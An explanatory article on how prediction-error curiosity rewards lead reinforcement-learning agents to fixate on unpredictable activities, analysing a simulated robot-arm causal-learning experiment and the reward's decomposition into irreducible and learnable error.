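# Procrastination in curiosity-driven exploration: how prediction-error rewards skew the data an agent collects

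## What is curiosity-driven exploration, and what is procrastination in it?

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of machine-learning methods for getting an artificial agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, to explore its surroundings without being told what to look for. The agent computes its own reward. In one widely used version, it predicts what will follow each action and receives a larger reward the further its prediction is from what happens. This reward is meant to make the agent move on from whatever it has learned to predict and gather experience that teaches it how its world works.

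Procrastination is one way curiosity-driven exploration goes wrong. The agent finds an activity that keeps producing prediction errors, continues to collect reward from it, and puts off other things it could learn. It stays with what surprises it rather than what it can already predict. As a result, it may hardly touch some objects or never enter some rooms.

### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

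These methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the parts of this process in the *Introduction* to their textbook. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called its policy. It learns by changing this policy to increase the total reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The state might be the arm's latest joint angles and velocities, the actions might be the voltages applied to its motors, and the reward might be +1 for each object it places.

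Most algorithms count later rewards for less than earlier ones. They maximise a discounted sum,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps late counts for about 37% of its face value, and a steady reward of 1 per step, kept up for ever, is worth 100 in total.

An agent can learn only from rewards it has come across, so it has to divide its time between actions that have earned rewards before and actions it has not tried. This is the exploration-exploitation dilemma, and it is worst when rewards are sparse, meaning zero at nearly every step. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that sits among toys with a ball out of reach. The robot can move the ball only by pushing a joystick that steers a toy crane into it. If the engineer rewards only movement of the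 ball, random trial and error will take too long to be practical, because most random motor commands do not even bring the hand to the joystick.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found the same difficulty in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was +1, in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal in their trials. After they added a reward for prediction errors, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

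Curiosity-driven exploration uses an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, independent of any task. Designers can add this reward to the task reward with some weight, or use it alone. Burda and colleagues used it alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. This also makes sense when the agent's only job is to collect data from which a model of the environment can learn. In that setting, nothing offsets a bias in the intrinsic reward.

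### Prediction error as a reward

The agent learns a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the robot arm, the model would take the motor command and the current positions of the gripper and objects, and predict their positions one step later. The prediction-error reward is an intrinsic reward that grows with the forward model's error on the transition the agent has just seen.

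*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces prediction-error rewards to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who made the reward proportional to the model's error at the current transition. In a follow-up the same year, he proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead.

If the forward model gives a probability for each possible next state, there is a natural way to score its error. Write s for the current state, a for the action and s′ for the state that follows. The reward is

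r = −log p(s′ | s, a),

a quantity known as surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome that the model considered certain earns 0, one with probability 1/2 earns 1, and one with probability 1/1,000 earns about 10. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested surprisal as an intrinsic reward, with encouraging results.

Many forward models return a single best guess ŝ of the next state rather than probabilities. The usual reward is then the squared distance between ŝ and the actual next state s′. If outcomes are assumed to scatter around ŝ in a bell curve of fixed width σ, the surprisal −log p(s′ | s, a) equals ‖s′ − ŝ‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant, so squared error and surprisal rank transitions in the same order.

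Burda and colleagues note that prediction error will be higher where the agent has spent little time and where the dynamics are complex. The argument for using this error as a reward depends on the first cause, but the reward is a single number, so its value doesn't show which cause produced it.

### What the model should predict

When the agent sees the world through a camera, predicting the next image pixel by pixel works badly. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching a tree in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps getting rewarded for watching leaves that don't affect it. They warn that the agent could fall into "an artificial curiosity trap and stall its exploration".

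Their solution, the intrinsic curiosity module, predicts features instead of pixels. The features, φ(s), are a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Pathak and colleagues wanted them to capture only what the agent can control and what can affect it. To learn such features rather than pick them by hand, they trained a second model, an inverse model, which receives φ(s) and φ(s′) and predicts the action that led from one to the other. This trains φ to keep whatever helps identify the action, with no incentive to keep anything else, so φ should leave out the leaves.

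The forward model then takes φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s′). Its scaled squared error is the reward:

r = (η/2) ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²,

where f is the forward model and η a scaling factor. The inverse model, the forward model and the policy all train together. In the game experiments φ reduced four successive grey-scale frames, each 42 pixels square, to 288 numbers.

Burda and colleagues compared curiosity-driven agents that used different kinds of features. Agents using raw pixels did badly in every environment. Those using features from the inverse model scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Agents using features from a network with random, frozen weights did nearly as well, at 70%, but the learned features seemed to carry over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

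The inverse model filters out only what is unrelated to the agent's actions. It protects much less against unpredictable events that the agent causes, because those events carry information about the action. Burda and colleagues observed that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can keep rewarding itself without making progress. Some applications don't need learned features. For example, an agent controlling a simulated robot arm can read the objects' positions directly from the simulator, so it doesn't have to learn which pixels to ignore.

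### The loop between policy, data and model

With a prediction-error reward, the forward model's errors affect what data the agent collects, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where the model is given its examples. The policy chooses the actions, which determine the data used to train the forward model. The model's errors then set the reward, and the reward changes the policy that collects the next batch.

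Burda and colleagues call these dynamics adversarial because the policy moves toward situations that the model predicts poorly, while the model gets better at predicting them. When this works well, the reward from each situation shrinks as the model learns to predict it, and the policy has to look elsewhere. This happened productively in the Atari game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. As the ball removes more bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and the model makes more errors. Losing the last life resets the wall to a uniform pattern that the model has seen many times. An agent rewarded only for prediction errors therefore learned to keep the ball in play, which also scored points. In Super Mario Bros., a similar agent discovered 11 levels without any reward from the game.

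But the loop has no step that checks coverage. The agent computes its reward only on transitions it has just experienced. If the policy stays away from an object, the agent collects no transitions with it, so there are no prediction errors on that object and no reward to lead the policy back. The agent is not penalized if its forward model is badly wrong about a part of the world it does not visit. Whether it visits that part depends on how much reward it can get where it already is.

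This would matter less if the intrinsic reward also improved the model by some other route. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) deliberately ruled that out by comparing 24 intrinsic rewards in a common learning system where each reward could affect the agent's model of the world only through the experience the agent collected. Rewards from the curiosity family, which includes prediction error and measures of uncertainty and learning progress, gave the strongest results overall. The plain prediction-error reward did especially well in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools. Its failures are worth taking seriously because the method is in current use and often works.

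### Where the word comes from

*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018), a post on Google's research blog, describes an agent that should be searching a maze for a prize but finds a television with a remote control that picks channels at random, and stays there. The post uses "procrastination" as a layperson's comparison for this behaviour. The paper behind the post, *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018), calls it "couch-potato" behaviour.

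The post also applied the comparison to a less artificial case. In some simulated mazes, the agent carried a laser-like gadget that was useless for finding the goal. An agent with the intrinsic curiosity module spent its time firing the gadget at the walls, because the marks it left were hard to predict. Savinov and Lillicrap thought the marks were predictable in principle, but that predicting them took more physics than the agent's model could capture, so even in 2018 "procrastination" covered more than attraction to pure chance.

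*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses "procrastination" to describe the behavior of a simulated robot arm that kept moving one cube and neglected two others. The paper calls this a common problem for curiosity-driven agents. The arm's job was to collect data, rather than find an external reward, so that a model could learn which variables influence the next value of which others. It put off the contact that would have revealed some of these dependencies.

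In the television maze the agent neglects a task, and with the cubes it neglects further learning. In both cases, one activity keeps producing reward because the model keeps failing to predict it, and the agent leaves other things it could learn unexplored. This sense of procrastination matters for the quality of the data. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses the word somewhat differently, for an agent that delays reaching a known kind of goal, for instance by turning left and right on the spot, because each extra step brings more exploration reward. That agent reaches its goal late, but it need not have a gap in what it knows.

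An agent procrastinates because its reward doesn't match the designer's purpose. The designer wants a model that is right about the whole environment, but rewards the agent when the model is wrong. As Sutton and Barto put it, the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward over the long run, and staying put may be an excellent way to do that. The agent therefore doesn't show the weakness of will that procrastination suggests in people, who know what would be best and fail to do it.

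Even a very patient agent can procrastinate. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for one case, a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then leaves the display dark. If the agent plays instead, the display responds to button presses with random digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The reward is the surprisal of each observation. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, the policies that maximise the discounted reward are exactly those that skip the inspection.

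The proof concerns policies that maximise the reward perfectly. An agent still in training might try the inspection a few times and keep what it learned. An agent that never inspects still hears the alarm if it rings. But while the alarm is silent, the agent cannot know after any finite wait whether it will ring later, and the display's surprises carry no information about the alarm.

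## What did the robot-arm experiment find?

Wang and colleagues compared three ways for a simulated robot arm to collect data. A model trained on data from an arm rewarded for prediction error found about 57% of the ways in which the arm, its actions and the objects around it influenced one another, compared with 59% when the arm moved at random and 61% when it was rewarded for exposing gaps in what the model had learned. These differences are small, and the one between prediction error and random movement is well within the variation between runs. The specific influences the model missed are more informative. With data from the prediction-error arm, it mainly missed how the two cubes that the arm had neglected could block its way.

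The data was meant for training a causal model. An ordinary forward model predicts every variable from all the others, including irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot, two doors and a wall clock. A model that has learned to use the clock to predict a door's angle may fail at an hour missing from its training data. Their method, causal dynamics learning, identifies which variables influence each variable and predicts it only from those.

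The causal graph shows all such influences (dependencies), including those of the action, as arrows (edges). A model can learn an edge only if the data include moments when that influence makes a difference, so the edges it can learn depend on the policy that collects the data.

### The table and the arm

The simulated arm has a gripper and works above a table with six objects:

- a red cube that the arm can push, grasp and lift
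- a green cube fixed to the table
- a blue cube that drifts at random and that the arm cannot move
- three markers that drift at random and never interact with the arm or the cubes.

Wang and colleagues included the blue cube to test whether the method would learn that the arm does not cause the cube's motion. The markers are distractors, meant to expose any reliance on coincidences in the model's predictions. The simulator places all six objects at new random positions at the start of each episode.

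The state consists of 23 numbers. Three are the coordinates of the gripper (the arm's end effector), two are its joint angles, and the other 18 are the coordinates of the cubes and markers. An action sets how far the gripper moves in each of three directions and how far it opens, but the graph treats the action as a single input. The next value of each variable can depend on any of the 23 current values and the action, so there are 23 × 24 = 552 possible edges.

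The end effector, the gripper and the red cube respond to the arm's actions. The green and blue cubes do not, but they can block the end effector, the gripper, and the red cube when the arm is pushing or holding it. The true graph therefore has edges from the green and blue cubes to everything the arm controls, although these cubes have an effect only when they block something. The markers affect only their own next positions.

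### How the method tests for a dependency

The method tests whether a variable x influences the next value of a variable y by comparing two predictions of y, one made from the action and all the current variables, and the other from the same information without x. In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues described this as checking whether x is needed to predict y.

The measure of the difference is the average, over the collected transitions, of

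log [ p(y′ | a, s) / p(y′ | a, s without x) ],

where y′ is the value that y actually took next, s the current state and a the action. This average is the conditional mutual information between x and y′. It is zero if x adds nothing to what the other variables already reveal, and the method draws an edge when it reaches a chosen threshold. Wang and colleagues computed it on data they had held back from training, so that a predictor could not score well by memorising its examples.

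Both predictions use all the other variables, so correlation alone isn't enough for an edge. If two variables move together only because the action drives both, knowing one doesn't help predict the other once the action is known. Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per pair is enough to establish a direct dependency, under assumptions that include a fully observed state and no influence between variables within a single time step. The proof uses exact probabilities, but in the experiment neural networks estimated them from the data. Each predicted variable had its own network, and a mask hid the input under test.

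The green cube's effect on the end effector shows why the data matter so much. While the gripper moves through free air, the cube's position doesn't help predict where the gripper goes next, so the predictions with and without it are equally good and the logarithm is about zero. When the gripper hits the cube, the stop can be predicted from the cube's position, while the prediction made without it is likely to be continued motion. The logarithm is then large, but the method averages it with the values from all the transitions in free air.

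Suppose knowing the cube's position adds 1 to the logarithm during contact and 0 otherwise. If contact occurs in one of every 1,000 transitions, the average is 0.001. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers that reuses this table, set the threshold at 0.002. At that threshold, the method would miss the edge unless contact occurred in at least one of every 500 transitions.

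An edge counts as real in the true graph however rarely the influence occurs. Wang (2026), the experiment's first author, lists this as a limitation in the doctoral thesis *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*. Wang gives the example of a computer mouse, which depends on a person's hand only while the hand holds it. The same difficulty arises with the green and blue cubes in the robot-arm experiment, where the model has to find dependencies that are always in the graph but visible in only a small share of the data.

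### The three data-collecting policies

Exploring the table one motor command at a time would be difficult, so Wang and colleagues gave the arm six skills. It could reach for an object or position, grasp, lift, push, open the gripper, or make a single small movement. Reaching, grasping, lifting and pushing could each take up to 50 motor actions. The policy chose among skills, but the model still learned from the individual motor actions.

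They then compared three policies for choosing the skills:

- **Curiosity** learned to maximise a prediction-error reward. The errors came from the causal predictor, which predicts each variable using only the influences found so far.
- **Uniform** chose skills and their settings at random, with equal probability, and did not learn.
- **PredDiff** learned to seek transitions where a predictor using all the variables did better than the causal predictor, which usually means that the graph is wrong there.

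The skills make the uniform policy a fairly strong baseline. A randomly chosen reach or push can take the gripper straight to an object, including a cube it cannot move, while random motor commands might seldom touch anything.

The curiosity reward also gave the agent some reason to visit the green and blue cubes. If the graph lacks the edge from the green cube to the end effector, the causal predictor makes an error when the cube stops the gripper, and the agent receives a reward for it. But the agent receives the same reward for an equally large error from any other cause. PredDiff largely removes this ambiguity, because it gives no reward when both predictors make equally large errors.

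### The scores

Wang and colleagues trained the causal model on the same amount of data from each policy and compared the resulting graphs with the true one. Accuracy is the share of all 552 possible edges that the model classified correctly as present or absent. Recall is the share of true edges that the model predicted, and precision is the share of predicted edges that were true. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds.

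| Policy | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 88.9% ± 0.2 | 0.573 ± 0.009 | 0.956 ± 0.022 |
| Uniform | 89.1% ± 0.6 | 0.593 ± 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.022 |
| PredDiff | 90.2% ± 0.3 | 0.612 ± 0.009 | 0.980 ± 0.006 |

The accuracies look high because most of the 552 possible edges do not exist, and a model gets credit for leaving them out. Edge counts are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues do not report them, but the published scores imply them.

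Let P be the number of true edges. With the curiosity policy, the model missed 0.427P of them. Its precision of 0.956 implies that it also predicted about 0.026P false edges, for a total of 0.453P errors. Its accuracy of 88.9% means that about 61 of its 552 answers were wrong, so 0.453P ≈ 61 and P ≈ 135. The scores for the other two policies also give about 135.

The description of the table leads to the same number. Eight variables respond to the arm: three for the end effector, two for the gripper and three for the red cube. If each depends on the action, all eight of these variables and the six coordinates of the green and blue cubes, there are 8 × 15 = 120 edges. Each of the remaining 15 variables depends only on its own previous value, which adds 15 edges for a total of 135.

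The model found about 77 of these 135 edges with the curiosity policy's data, 80 with the uniform policy's and 83 with PredDiff's. It also drew about four, five and two false edges respectively. Compared with the curiosity policy's data, PredDiff's therefore led the model to five or six more true edges, and the uniform policy's to about three more.

A graph with no edges would have scored 75.5% for accuracy, and one in which every variable depended only on its own past would have scored 79.7%. Against that baseline, the gap between 88.9% and 90.2% matters a little more than it seems to, but it is still small compared with what the model learned or failed to learn.

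The learning method made a much larger difference than the policy. Wang and colleagues also tried an older method, from Wang, Xiao and colleagues' *Task-Independent Causal State Abstraction* (2021), which learns the graph by penalising the model for each edge it uses. On PredDiff's data, it found only about 62 true edges, a recall of 0.459. That was about 21 fewer than the newer method found on the same data, roughly four times the drop from switching PredDiff to curiosity.

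### Why the curious arm neglected two cubes

Wang and colleagues attribute the curiosity policy's missing edges to procrastination. The red cube's next position is harder to predict when the arm is moving it than when it lies still. The agent could therefore keep its reward up by moving the red cube, and it did this instead of interacting with the green and blue cubes. The missing edges included, in particular, the dependencies of the end effector on these two cubes.

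The arm thus stayed with what its model predicted badly and neglected the green cube, whose position is trivial to predict because it never moves. The model had yet to learn how the cube affects the arm, and that produces a prediction error only if the arm runs into the cube.

Wang and colleagues describe the source of the reward in two slightly different ways. In the main text, the agent repeats a transition "with large stochasticity", while in the appendix the moving cube is harder to predict. The second description fits the table better, because the simulator adds random steps to the blue cube and the markers, but the paper mentions no such noise in the red cube's motion. A better model might therefore have reduced at least some of the prediction errors that the agent was rewarded for.

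The uniform policy's graphs contained more false edges than PredDiff's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policy not seeking out transitions where the graph was still wrong. Compared with the curiosity policy, the uniform policy had slightly higher mean recall and slightly lower mean precision, but each graph had only a few false edges, so the difference in precision amounts to about one edge.

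### How much weight the result can bear

The experiment gives stronger evidence of a difference between curiosity and PredDiff than between curiosity and random choice. Curiosity and PredDiff differed in recall by 0.039, more than four times the standard deviation of either. The uniform policy, which chose skills at random, had a standard deviation of 0.042, about twice the difference between its mean recall and that of each other policy. With three runs, these scores are not enough to tell whether the prediction-error reward did worse than random choice. It did not do measurably better, which is already a poor result for a policy that had to learn what to do.

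The thresholds are another reason for caution. For each run, Wang and colleagues searched for the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. This search requires the true graph, which someone using the method on an unknown environment would not have. The search probably inflates the scores, but it doesn't necessarily favour one policy, because all three benefited from it.

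The policies rank in the same order by area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge gets a higher test value than a randomly chosen absent one. It was 0.784 for curiosity, 0.792 for uniform and 0.805 for PredDiff. Again, the uniform policy's spread overlaps those of the other two, while curiosity and PredDiff are clearly separated.

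It is harder to judge how far procrastination explains the missing edges. Wang and colleagues report observing the behaviour and show the learned graphs with the errors marked, but they do not report how often the arm touched each cube under each policy. Those counts would show whether the curious arm touched the green and blue cubes less often than the other two arms did, and by how much.

The model missed more than a third of the true edges with every policy, so procrastination cannot be the whole explanation. Even with PredDiff's data, it missed about 52 of them and captured only part of the dependencies on the green and blue cubes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to infrequent interactions, so even an agent rewarded for finding gaps in the graph apparently made contact with these cubes only rarely.

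Some of the missing edges don't involve the green and blue cubes. The coordinates of these two cubes account for 48 of the 135 true edges: 18 lead to the end effector, 12 to the gripper and 18 to the red cube. A model that missed all 48 but found every other edge would have a recall of 0.644, higher than any of the three policies achieved. With the curiosity policy's data, the model missed about 58 edges, so at least ten of them were elsewhere in the graph.

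Some of the shortfall probably comes from the kind of model. The networks in this experiment were explicit models, which output a prediction directly from the current state and action. An implicit model instead scores each candidate next state and predicts the one with the highest score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that implicit models identified dependencies more accurately in robot-manipulation environments. In the thesis, Wang connects this with contact, because an object does not respond to the robot until the two touch, and explicit models have trouble with such abrupt changes. Better data alone might therefore not have recovered all the missing edges.

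Some evidence suggests that a script can expose these contacts without curiosity. For the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues used a nearly identical table and a hand-written policy that spent half its time pushing, 40% picking things up and 10% moving at random. The resulting graph was correct for whole objects, including the green and blue cubes' influence on the end effector, but had errors for single coordinates. The scores cannot be compared directly with those of the three policies because the learning method and state variables were different.

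The comparison of policies also depends on this one table. Wang and colleagues collected data with random or scripted policies in their other test environments, and the thesis repeats the 2022 accuracies without adding new runs. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* adopted PredDiff for its first stage of data collection and reported a fit of around 90% with the true graph. This suggests that the general level of accuracy is reproducible, but the paper did not test PredDiff against a prediction-error reward.

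Even the amount of data is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' text and the thesis both give 1.8 million transitions for each policy, but a table of settings in the 2022 appendix lists 28.8 million transitions and 1.8 million training steps. The larger number is 16 times the smaller, so the arm may have collected 16 transitions for each training step, but neither work explains the discrepancy. The comparison between policies still holds if they all had the same amount of data, but it's unclear how much experience was still too little to reveal a third of the graph.

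A limit on the model's predicted standard deviations may have increased the curious arm's focus on the red cube. The model predicted a bell curve for each coordinate, and Wang and colleagues kept its standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.01 to reduce overfitting. The upper limit is large enough for the markers, whose random steps have a standard deviation of 0.01, but it may have been too small for a fast-moving cube.

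If the model's prediction of one coordinate is wrong by 0.03 and the standard deviation is at its limit of 0.01, the error adds 0.03² / (2 × 0.01²) = 4.5 to the surprisal. If the model could raise the standard deviation to 0.03, the error would add only 0.5, and the higher standard deviation would add log 3, or about 1.1, for a total of 1.6. Assuming the curiosity reward was the surprisal, as the use of a probabilistic predictor suggests, the limit would nearly have tripled this part of the reward. Wang and colleagues do not report how large the errors on the red cube were or how the curiosity policy behaved without the limit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

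## Why does a prediction-error reward hold an agent to one activity?

A prediction-error reward includes some error that the forward model can never remove. An activity with enough of this error keeps earning reward however often the agent repeats it, so the agent stays if other activities would earn less. An activity that the model can learn to predict may hold the agent just as strongly at first, but its reward shrinks until another activity earns more. Most of this follows from the definition of the reward. Researchers have much less direct evidence about how long real agents stay, and why.

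Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, reviewed his earlier prediction-error reward. As the model improves, the reward falls, and the controller gets "bored" and turns to what the model cannot yet predict. But he warned that if part of the environment is random, the controller will focus on that part and keep receiving reward with no prospect of a better model. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, traced the flaw to his having "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high.

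The 1991 paper argues for this warning but does not test it. Its experiment compared random search with Schmidhuber's remedy, which rewards improvement in the model, and included no agent rewarded for raw error.

### What the reward is made of

Let p be the true probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action, and q the probability that the model assigns to it. The surprisal of an outcome is −log q, which equals −log p + log(p/q). Averaging over the outcomes that really occur gives

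expected reward = H(p) + D(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how random it is. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, which is zero when the model's probabilities are right and positive otherwise. The agent's reward is the sum of the two, but learning can reduce only the divergence.

For example, suppose an agent can toss a fair coin or press a switch that always turns on a light. At the start, its model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the light a probability of 0.3. The agent earns an average reward of 1.74 bits per toss, of which 1 is entropy and 0.74 is divergence. It also earns 1.74 bits for pressing the switch, all of it divergence. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason at the start to prefer the switch, although the model has more than twice as much to learn from it. Once the model has learned both, the agent earns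 nothing for pressing the switch but still earns an average of 1 bit per toss, however long it continues.

The average squared error is likewise the variance of the next state plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true mean. Training can reduce only the distance.

Even an ideal learner would still be rewarded for randomness it cannot learn to predict. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a predictor that weighs every possible environment by its probability given the data so far. For such a predictor, expected surprisal equals the information the agent expects to gain about the rules of its environment, plus the entropy that would remain if it knew those rules. This entropy does not vanish as the agent learns which environment it is in.

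### When the model is too weak

A model can fail to predict an outcome even when that outcome is perfectly regular. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, a model with too little capacity, or missing observations can cause "exactly the same problem" as true randomness. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Only error from too little data is a good guide to exploration.

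The split above extends to this case. Let q* be the best prediction that the model could reach with its design and inputs. Then

expected reward = H(p) + D(p ‖ q*) + [D(p ‖ q) − D(p ‖ q*)].

Training can remove only the part in square brackets, so the other two terms form a floor under the reward. A better model would remove D(p ‖ q*), but more data won't reduce it for the model the agent has. If training stalls before the model reaches q*, the effective floor is higher. *Curiosity-Critic* describes such a floor for models with finite capacity and training time, and proposes subtracting an estimate of it from the reward.

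According to Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, prediction error is a fair stand-in for learning if the model can represent what it is trying to learn and if each round of training improves it without it having to learn easier things first. A model that outputs a single best guess fails the first condition wherever the outcome is random, so its error there stays high.

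The robot arm's model may have had a floor of this kind for the red cube. Wang and colleagues gave the model the cube's position but not its velocity or orientation. If the cube was sliding or turning, identical states could lead to different next positions, and no model could predict which from these inputs. The limit on the model's predicted standard deviation could have raised the floor further by adding surprisal that more training would not have removed.

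The evidence that weak models trap agents in practice is mixed. In Savinov and Lillicrap's mazes, a weak model seems to have trapped the agent that fired a gadget at the walls. But Burda and colleagues did not observe this effect in any of their games, and they had to build an environment to demonstrate the problem with randomness.

### Error that the agent cannot influence

Even a large unlearnable error does not attract the agent if its expected size is the same at every step whatever the agent does. An expected error of c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's expected discounted reward, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

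On the robot arm's table, for example, the simulator moves the blue cube at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.002 in each coordinate. The markers move about five times as far. The arm cannot push the blue cube or the markers, and the agent reads all their positions at every step, so it cannot avoid their randomness or seek out more of it. The red cube's prediction error, by contrast, rises when the arm moves it. This would explain the curious arm's preference for the red cube, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

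The argument is exact for the entropy of the blue cube's motion, but an imperfect model might predict that motion less accurately when the arm is in some positions, and this difference could steer the agent until the model improved. The arm can also hit the blue cube, which causes an error in predicting the arm's own position, and this error does depend on the agent's actions.

The constant also cancels only if every policy collects it for the same number of steps. Burda and colleagues note that in some Atari games, a reward of +1 for every step survived is enough for a high score, because the agent learns to prolong the episode. They therefore let the agent's rewards continue past the end of each game, so that dying was a transition like any other.

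When an agent sees only part of its surroundings, noise already present in the environment can steer it too, because its own movements determine how much of that noise it sees. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes this noise from noise that the agent triggers, for instance by pressing a button. Kim and colleagues placed an agent at the centre of a virtual room with different moving objects in its four quadrants, and let it see at most one kind of behaviour at a time. The agent could not affect the object that moved at random, but it could choose whether to look at it.

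A curiosity reward affects an agent's choice only if it differs between actions. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, considers another kind of curiosity, in which an agent values information about a hidden position that it reads through a noisy sensor. The agent can stay at 0 or move to 2. If the sensor's noise has a variance of 1 everywhere, both actions yield about 0.55 nats of information (nats are the unit for natural logarithms), so the information term doesn't affect the choice. If the variance is instead 1 plus the square of the position, staying yields 0.55 nats and moving only 0.17, which gives the agent a reason to stay.

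A surprisal reward would rank these two actions in the opposite order. The predicted variance of the reading is 3 if the agent stays and 7 if it moves, so the expected surprisal is about 1.97 nats for staying and 2.39 for moving. The agent would move to where the sensor is noisier, because the extra noise raises the expected surprisal more than the loss of information lowers it.

### Why a detour may not be worth it

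Action-dependent error explains why an activity attracts the agent, but not why the agent gives up a larger reward elsewhere. That also depends on what the agent would lose by getting there. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the discount factor of 0.95, which Wang and colleagues list for their data-collecting agent.

Suppose that pushing the red cube earns 0.30 per step, not counting the constant background from the blue cube and the markers. If the agent pushes for ever, the discounted total is

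0.30 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.0.

The agent could instead go and touch the green cube. The trip takes ten steps that earn nothing. Contact then earns 2.0, once, because the model did not predict that the cube would stop the gripper. The way back takes ten more unpaid steps, after which the agent resumes pushing at 0.30 per step. This plan is worth

0.95¹⁰ × 2.0 + 0.95²¹ × 6.0 ≈ 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2.

The agent therefore stays with the red cube. Touching the green cube earns nearly seven times as much reward as a step of pushing, but the agent would have to give up 21 steps of pushing to make the trip. How much the model would learn from the contact affects the choice only through the single reward of 2.0.

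If pushing earns a reward of x per step, staying is worth 20x and the detour is worth about 1.20 + 6.81x. These are equal at x ≈ 0.09, so the agent takes the detour only when pushing earns less than this.

Rescaling the reward does not change the agent's choice between pushing and contact, because it divides the rewards for both by the same number. Burda and colleagues divided their rewards by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of rewards varied, which helps the agent learn when rewards shrink over time.

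### Delay and permanent fixation

The agent leaves only if the reward for pushing falls below 0.09, which requires the model to learn to predict the pushed cube well enough. In that case, the agent procrastinates for a time and then takes the detour. If the reward levels off above 0.09, the agent never leaves, however much data it collects.

The floor also affects the length of a delay. Suppose that the part of the reward above the floor shrinks by 63% with every 10,000 steps of pushing, and that the agent always values pushing at its present rate. An agent that foresaw the decline would leave sooner, but with γ = 0.95 it looks only about 20 steps ahead, so the difference would be negligible. Starting from 0.30 per step, the delays would be:

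| Floor of the reward for pushing | Steps of pushing before the detour is worth more |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 12,000 |
| 0.05 | about 18,000 |
| 0.08 | about 30,000 |
| 0.10 | never |

These four agents would all behave the same way over 10,000 steps. To tell a delay from a permanent fixation, one would have to run the agent much longer or measure whether its reward was still falling. Wang and colleagues do not report how the curious arm's reward changed over time, so their experiment does not show whether the arm would eventually have turned to the other cubes.

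Burda and colleagues placed a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs, agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently. However, the agents also received a reward of +1 at the goal, which could have drawn them away from the television, so the runs don't show that an agent with only a prediction-error reward would have left.

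*Curiosity-Critic* provides more direct evidence that the floor matters. Its grid world contained learnable and unlearnable transitions, and the agents it compared trained the same kind of model but received different rewards. Subtracting an estimate of the floor from the error led to faster learning and a more accurate final model than rewarding the raw error.

### What lengthens the delay

The example assumes that every trip to the green cube ends in an informative collision. If only one trip in four did, the average reward per trip would be 0.5 instead of 2.0, and the reward for pushing would have to fall to about 0.023 before the detour yielded more. If the reward for pushing never fell below 0.05, a delay of 18,000 steps would become permanent. This is only a calculation, but the infrequent contacts with the green and blue cubes in the robot-arm experiment give some support to the premise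 that informative collisions are rare.

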